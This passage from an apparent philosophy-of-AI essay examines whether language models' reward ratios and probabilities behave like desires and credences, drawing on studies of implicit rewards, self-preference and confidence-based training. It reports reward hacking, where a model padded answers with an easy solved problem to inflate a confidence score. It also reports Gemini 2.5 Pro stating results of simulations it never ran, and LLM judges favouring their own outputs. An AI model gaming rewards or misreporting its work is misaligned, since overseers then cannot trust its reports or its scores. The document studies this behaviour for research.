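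This arrangement would let the final layer represent beliefs about goodness explicitly, whereas a ratio only implies them. A commenter doubts that the truthful layer would work. If someone asks how many fingers they are holding up behind their back, a model imitating an all-knowing author would probably name a number, although it has no way of knowing. This objection looks right, and it shows that training a separate layer for truth would not by itself turn that layer's probabilities into the model's own credences. Neither proposal includes an experiment, so evidence about ratios has to come from models trained in the usual way.

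### How well implicit rewards track quality

The derivation describes an ideal tuned distribution, and a real one could differ from it in ways that stop the ratio from reflecting the reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. A model trained by stopping early may have no particular β, in which case the formula doesn't guarantee that its ratios reflect the reward.

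We can test the ratio directly on preference data, which contain pairs of responses in which someone has judged one better. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two ways of scoring such pairs. An explicit reward model adds a small output layer to a language model and trains it to score a response from the network's internal representation of that response. An implicit reward model uses β times the logarithm of the tuned-to-base ratio as the score. They trained both from the same language models, on the same pairs and with the same measure of error. Accuracy was the share of new pairs in which the response judged better got the higher score, so guessing would give 50%.

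One experiment strongly favours using the ratio rather than π alone. The task was to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. The implicit reward model, built on a language model with a billion parameters, picked the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. The same billion-parameter language model generated no correct routes.

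Razin and colleagues prove that these two results are compatible. Correct responses can outscore incorrect ones by a margin δ even if the total probability of the correct responses grows by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). If that factor is 10 and the correct responses start with a total probability of one in a billion, they need only reach one in a hundred million. The tuned model will still almost never produce them, but their ratio π/p0 is high. Their probability under π is low because they are rare under p0, and dividing by p0 removes that effect.

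The implicit reward models did much worse when the wording changed. In a controlled experiment, four language models had to agree or disagree with statements. Four phrases expressing agreement counted as the better responses, and four expressing disagreement counted as the worse ones. Both kinds of reward model scored 100% on these phrases. When the researchers replaced them with other phrases that meant the same, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%, which means they nearly always ranked disagreement above agreement.

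They then trained reward models from six language models of one to eight billion parameters, on either general chat or mathematics data. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
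| Mathematics | New pairs from the same set | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Pairs from another mathematics set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward had a clear lead in only one case, where the models had trained on chat and the test used mathematics and code. The researchers do not claim to explain this lead. The implicit reward's other two leads, of 0.1 and 1.2 points, were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. In the chat tests, even a perfect scorer might not reach 100%, because people disagree about quality. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which human judges agreed with each other on 68% and 72% of comparisons. But this disagreement can't explain why the explicit model beat the implicit one by more than ten points on the same pairs, or why the implicit models trained on mathematics were barely better than guessing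 on a different set of mathematics problems.

Razin and colleagues trace the problem to how training changes token probabilities. An explicit reward model's score depends on the internal representation of a response, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings, so training that raises the score of one usually raises the others too. An implicit reward model can increase its score for a response only by making that exact sequence of tokens more probable. If two tokens are likely alternatives in the same place, making one more probable can make the other less probable. For the simplified case of one-token responses and fixed internal representations, they prove that an implicit reward model never does better than guessing on tokens absent from its training data.

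The ideal formula avoids this defect because responses with equal rewards have equal ratios, however common they are. Suppose a base model, asked for the capital of France, gives "Paris" and "It's Paris" probability 0.45 each and "Lyon" 0.1. Training on a preference for "Paris" over "Lyon" changes these to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 respectively. The ratio is then 1.78 for "Paris", 0.5 for "Lyon" and 0.33 for "It's Paris", so one correct wording ranks below the wrong answer. These figures are consistent as desirabilities, but they describe an agent who cares more about the phrase than the fact. If we group the correct wordings before dividing, their ratio is 0.95/0.9 = 1.06, which puts the right answer first again. Grouping works here because "Paris" gains more probability than "It's Paris" loses, which need not be so in general.

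The researchers also removed the starting model's probabilities from the implicit reward to see whether they caused the gap, but it remained. The choice of starting model still affects what the ratio means. In most of these experiments, developers had already tuned the starting model to follow instructions, so the ratio reflects only the last round of training. If an earlier round had rewarded politeness and the last round rewarded only correct arithmetic, a polite reply and a rude one with the same correct sum could have the same ratio. To include the value placed on politeness, we would have to divide by the base model's probability, p0.

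## Do the theorem's premises hold of a language model?

The tuned-to-base ratio can serve as a desirability, but Lewis's theorem applies to an agent who also has, for each answer, a credence that it is good, and who revises that credence by conditionalization. A language model may have no such credence, or may revise it in some other way. The theorem would then not apply to the model's probabilities, but they might also no longer look like credences.

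### Where is the proposition that an answer is good?

A probability function is defined on a fixed set of propositions, called its algebra. For the tuned distribution π, the basic possibilities are complete responses, so every proposition in its algebra is a set of responses. The algebra includes "The reply recommends answer c" but not "Answer c gets the stain out", because the model could write the same reply whether or not the stain comes out.

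So this algebra usually contains no proposition that can serve as Å. The exception is a task like programming, where a checker passes or fails each wording, so "the reply passes" is a set of responses. But then the wording alone settles whether a particular reply is good, so the proposition that it is good has a probability of 1 or 0, which is one of Lewis's trivial cases. Lewis's proofs therefore don't apply, but the arguments about adding and averaging still do, because they require only two possible responses.

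We can enlarge the algebra by making evaluation part of the text. Suppose each text contains a verdict on answer c, "good" or "bad", followed by the model's choice of whether to give c. All four combinations of verdict and choice now have a probability, as Lewis's proof requires. But Å is now only the proposition that the word "good" appears as the verdict. A model imitating a flattering reviewer might give "good" a probability of 0.99 whatever the answer.

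Alternatively, an interpreter can add facts about goodness that appear nowhere in the text, as we did when we added G to the base distribution. Lewis's proof also needs the probability that c would work when the model recommends something else. The reward doesn't provide it, because it scores only the replies the model gives. The interpreter will probably assume that the chemistry of wine stains doesn't depend on the model's choice, which makes A and Å independent. They were also independent for the agent in the bridge example before the friend's remark, and the proof can start from there. But the interpreter has supplied both Å and its independence from A.

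### Prompts as evidence

Given a prompt, a language model calculates the probabilities of possible continuations. If its token probabilities define a single distribution over whole texts, the model is conditionalizing that distribution on the proposition that the text begins with the prompt. This follows from multiplying token probabilities together, so it holds whether or not the probabilities are reasonable.

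But a model can learn only opening strings in this way. In the texts that give a verdict on c and then a choice, "A or Å" is true of "good, c", "good, not c" and "bad, c". The only opening string these three share is the empty one, which also begins "bad, not c". So no prompt can convey exactly "A or Å", and for the same reason none can convey exactly "not both A and Å". Williams questioned the assumption that an agent can learn any proposition, and for such a model that assumption is false.

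This is only a partial escape, because the reasoning behind Lewis's 1988 proof works with ordinary prompts. Suppose a user has asked about a stain and is equally likely to add "It's wool" or "It's cotton". Let A be the proposition that the reply recommends hot water. Its probability is 0.2 for wool and 0.8 for cotton, and hot water has a 0.1 chance of being good for wool and 0.9 for cotton. The figures are the same as in the example of Frederic and the pirates, but here every piece of evidence is an opening string. Desire-as-Belief fails in the same way, since C(Å) is 0.5 but V(A) is 0.74 before the user names the fabric.

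The conflict arises because the model is more likely to recommend hot water where hot water works. Developers train models to fit their advice to the situation, and the better a model does this, the further it is from satisfying Desire-as-Belief when the prompt doesn't specify the situation.

A user could also type "Either you will recommend c or c would work", much as the friend did in the bridge example. Strictly, the model's new evidence is that the text contains this sentence, not that the sentence is true. If the model treated the sentence as certain, an interpreter could describe it as learning "A or Å", but its other probabilities need not change as conditionalization requires. Reordering or repeating sentences can also change the probabilities, because it changes the opening string. Russell and Hawthorne's theorems assume that order and repetition make no difference, so they apply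 to the claims in a prompt only if the model's probabilities don't depend on how those claims are ordered or repeated.

### Training as an update

Reward training changes the distribution itself. Conditionalizing on a set of responses would multiply the probability of every response in the set by the same factor. Tuning multiplied the probabilities of the three stain answers by different factors, so it was not conditionalization on any set of responses. The change matches conditionalization only if we add G.

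Jeffrey's more general rule fits the change even without G, but only because it fits any change when the agent's experience bears directly on each separate response. Once we add G, the two rules make different predictions. Conditionalizing on G makes the model certain that c is good, given that it answers c. Under Jeffrey's rule, training changes only how often the model gives each answer, so that conditional probability stays at 0.9. We could test which description fits better by asking the tuned model how likely c is to work. Neither has to fit, because training could change that judgement to any value.

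Training may also break the premise that values stay fixed. A developer who rewards brevity this month and thoroughness the next may be changing what the model favours rather than giving it new information. Lewis's proofs concern changes of belief, so they don't cover a change in values.

| Propositions available | Is there an Å? | Arguments that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of responses | Only where wording settles goodness, and then it is certain | Adding and averaging |
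| Sets of texts that include verdicts | Yes, as a written verdict | Those, plus the wool-and-cotton argument |
| Texts plus facts about goodness | Yes, supplied by an interpreter | All of Lewis's proofs, if the model conditionalizes on the claims in its prompts |

### Asking a model whether an answer is good

Suppose the model has just recommended c, and the user asks how likely c is to work. The recommendation is already in the context, so the reply estimates C(Å given A), not C(Å). To estimate C(Å), we would have to ask about c before the model recommended anything. Even then, the user's mention of c would be some evidence that c is worth considering.

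Desire-as-Belief and Invariance together require the two estimates to be equal, but a difference between them can be rational. Someone who knows nothing about stains should think c more likely to work after hearing that a reliable model recommends it. A difference is harder to justify when a model evaluates its own answer with no more information than it had when it answered. If the model gave c a probability of 0.6 and then sampled c from its probabilities, the result provides no new information about stains.

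A good test would show a model the same answer in its own earlier turn and in a user's message, and ask the same question about it each time. Some answers should be the model's own and others inserted by the experimenter, to separate the effect of position from that of familiar wording. The set should include both right and wrong answers. A gap between the two positions would count against Independence. To test Desire-as-Belief, we would also need a separate measure of how strongly the model favours giving each answer.

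Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, used a design close to this one. They asked models two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. A second prompt then either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". The prompt also either gave advice from a fictitious second model, whose accuracy was stated, or gave no advice. Gemma 3 12B, which answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it couldn't see the first one and 13.1% of the time when it could. When it could see its first answer and got no advice, it never changed its answer. Seeing the first answer also raised its confidence in that option, although that answer gave it no new information about the city.

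This looks like C(Å given A) exceeding C(Å) without good reason. But the researchers measured confidence in an option by the probability of its token, which is also the probability that the model will choose that option again. A tendency to repeat earlier answers would raise this probability even if the model's credence that the answer is right had not risen. So the experiment cannot fully separate belief in an answer from an inclination to give it.

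The models also violated Bayes' theorem when they updated on the advice. If a model is 70% confident in one option and an adviser with 70% accuracy recommends the other, its confidence should fall to 50%. The models gave opposing advice far too much weight compared with supporting advice.

Other studies use ratings, which are less directly tied to the inclination to repeat an answer. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models often rated the same output more favourably when it appeared in their own turn than when it appeared in a user's. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) finds that labelling an answer as the judge's own or as someone else's can bias the rating in either direction.

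A model can appear to prefer its own work without being biased towards it, because a model that gets a hard question wrong will probably also judge answers to it badly, whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a wrong answer from a similarly capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference. Familiar style could also matter. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to reduce self-preference in open-ended tasks by changing the style of responses and the data used in later training.

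### Escaping by incoherence

The wool-and-cotton argument assumed that the model's credence in Å before the fabric was specified was the average of its possible later credences. A model could avoid the contradiction by starting at 0.74, to match V(A), and then moving to 0.1 or 0.9. But by its own probabilities, its credence would then fall to 0.5 on average. It would pay up to 74p for a ticket worth £1 if hot water is good, even though its expected valuation of the ticket a moment later would be 50p.

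Real language models sometimes break this rule. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which they violated its general form, the martingale property, even in simple simulated settings. This property requires that an agent's predictions not drift in a foreseeable direction as it sees data drawn from those same predictions.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained only on text prediction, which therefore correspond to p0. One example compared the probabilities of "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" after "My favourite author is", with and without an earlier remark about preferring social observers. Bayes' theorem uses the probability of the remark when each author's name comes first to predict how far the odds should shift. Across 6,460 comparisons, predicted and actual shifts agreed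 better in larger models, with a correlation of 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model and 0.74 for a 15-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model.

Every model's probabilities shifted too little. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the slope relating actual to predicted shifts was 0.457. At that slope, evidence that should multiply the odds by 8 would multiply them by only about 2.6.

A model can fail this test and still conditionalize perfectly on opening strings. "I prefer social observers. My favourite author is Jane Austen" and the same sentences in reverse order are different texts, so the laws of probability allow the model to give them different probabilities. This counts as a failure only if we treat both texts as expressing the same pair of claims. So whether a model "updates coherently" also depends on the choice of algebra.

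Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models to state their probabilities and looked for Dutch books, sets of bets that the stated probabilities make acceptable but that together lose money whatever happens. A model breaks a rule of probability, for example, if it gives a film a higher probability of scoring at least 95% with critics than of scoring at least 90%. When they asked related questions in separate chats, they found Dutch books in more than half of the scenarios for nearly every combination of model and rule. When they asked within one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. If we want to attribute a single credence function, we should probably attribute it to a conversation rather than to the model.

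They then tested updating on invented proteins. Each model received the prior probabilities of eight protein classes, the full statistical rules for six experiments, and the results so far. Models that had to answer without reasoning ended up giving the true class, on average, a probability over 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian experimenter would. With reasoning, several models came very close to the exact probabilities. A harder version had no exact formula, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the results of simulations it had not run. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a proper simulation and matched the Bayesian experimenter.

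*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that models' beliefs change in a roughly Bayesian way early in a game, but less so as play continues.

A model that can do the protein calculations can easily do Lewis's. Given the credences from the bridge example and the friend's news, it would revise those credences as the agent there did. The restriction to opening strings no longer exempts it from the theorem, because it is revising numbers that it writes down, not the probabilities of its next tokens. The theorem therefore applies most directly to the models that update best. If such a model's stated desire for the bridge equalled its stated belief that the bridge would be good, one of the two would have to change after the news in a way that breaks the rules.

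### One belief behind many answers

Some talk of credence may still be justified for a less coherent model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain that, according to interpretationists, a system has beliefs and desires if they make sense of its behaviour as rational. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) based a statistical test on this idea. They tested whether a single number for each case, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to many different questions about that case.

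The study used 500 cases in each of three areas. In the medical cases, the unknown fact was whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the deception game Werewolf, it was whether a player was a werewolf, and in the social science cases, it was which version of an experiment produced the higher average result. Nine models answered 16 questions about each case. Three asked how likely the fact was, and thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Some decision questions included a stated probability threshold, a bet, or penalties for each kind of mistake.

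The researchers inferred the hidden number from one group of answers and used it to predict the other group. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would give 50%. They also explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much worse for less capable models. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve them. For the most capable models, the answer to one plain request for a probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of the full set of answers.

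These results support attributing credences to the models, but not the boldest proposal, that π(A) is both a credence and a desirability. Suppose a model's hidden probability that a patient has the disease is 0.15. If it follows its instructions, it will recommend screening when the threshold is 10% but not when it is 20%. It should accept a bet that wins nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise, but refuse a bet that wins only four for the same possible loss. The belief stays the same while the favoured action changes with the payoffs, as Humeans would expect. The strongest models came close to following the stated thresholds. Weaker ones treated equivalent decisions differently and often required a higher probability before they would bet.

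The hidden number is also a belief about kidneys or werewolves, not about whether the model's own reply is good. It is not entirely stable either. In another experiment, two models each wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about a case and gave five probabilities after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

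It therefore seems reasonable to attribute credences to the strongest models, as an idealisation that fits a conversation better than a set of weights. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) similarly allows that a decision maker's reported beliefs can be the ones it acts on even if they don't obey all the laws of probability. But a model that avoids Lewis's contradiction only by violating those laws does not vindicate Desire-as-Belief, which was a thesis about rational agents. Williams notes that desire and belief in goodness might still match within a single state of mind, but he worries that the match would be too fragile to serve as an ideal, because the slightest information could destroy it.

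### Confidence as the reward

Some developers have deliberately tied reward to confidence. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained models without correct answers or human ratings. The only reward was "self-certainty", the average distance of the model's next-token probabilities from an even spread over its vocabulary, so more confident responses received more reward.

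The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-3B solved before training, after training with correct answers, and after training on self-certainty. Both kinds of training used the same 7,500 mathematics problems.

| Test | Before | Correct answers | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3 | 82.6 | 79.2 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
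| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 9.3 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| CRUXEval (predicting what code does) | 23.6 | 34.1 | 41.6 |

The gains are impressive for a method that never checks an answer, but they depended on measuring confidence with the current version of the model. When a fixed copy of the original model scored confidence instead, the trained model learned after about 100 steps to add an easy, already solved problem to its answer. This raised its score while its accuracy collapsed.

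Later studies found that the gains tend not to last even when the scorer changes with the model. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained three base models on self-certainty and two similar rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then fell, eventually below its starting level. A model specialised in mathematics kept improving, but models already tuned to follow instructions gained little. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards based on confidence or on agreement among a model's own answers. It also found early gains followed by decline, and even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps.

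The formula for the ideal tuned distribution helps explain this. One of the five rewards is essentially the logarithm of the model's own probability for a response. With β at 1, one ideal round of training on that logarithm squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the stain example, the probabilities of a, b and c change from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A second round raises the probability of a to about 0.94. But a is the worst answer, so the chance that a reply is good falls from 0.36 to 0.27 and then to 0.22. If a had a 0.9 chance of working and c had a 0.2 chance, a single round would instead raise the chance of a good reply from 0.71 to 0.81.

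He and colleagues call this sharpening. They trained a model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, and in 22 of them training only made the model more confident of the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. *Less Data Approximates More* (2026) points out that self-certainty doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) examined training that rewards agreement with a model's most common answer, and found that removing the cases where that answer was wrong stabilised the training.

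Some models end up giving the same answer to every problem, which sharpening one problem at a time doesn't explain. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, traces this to parameters that all the problems share. A slight general bias towards one answer is rewarded on every problem at once, and with more problems the preference on each one takes longer to settle, which gives the bias more time to grow. This fits He and colleagues' finding that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but not with 512 or more. Ding prevented the collapse in a small network by removing the shared direction, and restoring that direction brought the collapse back.

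*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that training on verified answers also produces overconfidence, because rewarding whole responses as right or wrong concentrates probability on a few of them. The decline doesn't necessarily rule out the approach. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) uses self-certainty only to compare responses with one another, and reports larger gains than earlier methods of this kind.

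The ideal sharpening process closely resembles the result that Desire-as-Belief implies opinionation or indifference, because repeated squaring leaves a distribution unchanged only if it puts all its probability on one response or divides it equally among several. But this is an analogy, not a consequence of the theorem. An opinionated agent is certain which propositions are true, whereas a collapsed model is nearly certain to give a particular reply. The theorem excludes combinations of belief and desire that break certain rules, and it does not describe a process that drives agents towards certainty. The model's collapse comes from a feedback loop, which developers can interrupt by training on fewer problems or by checking the answers.
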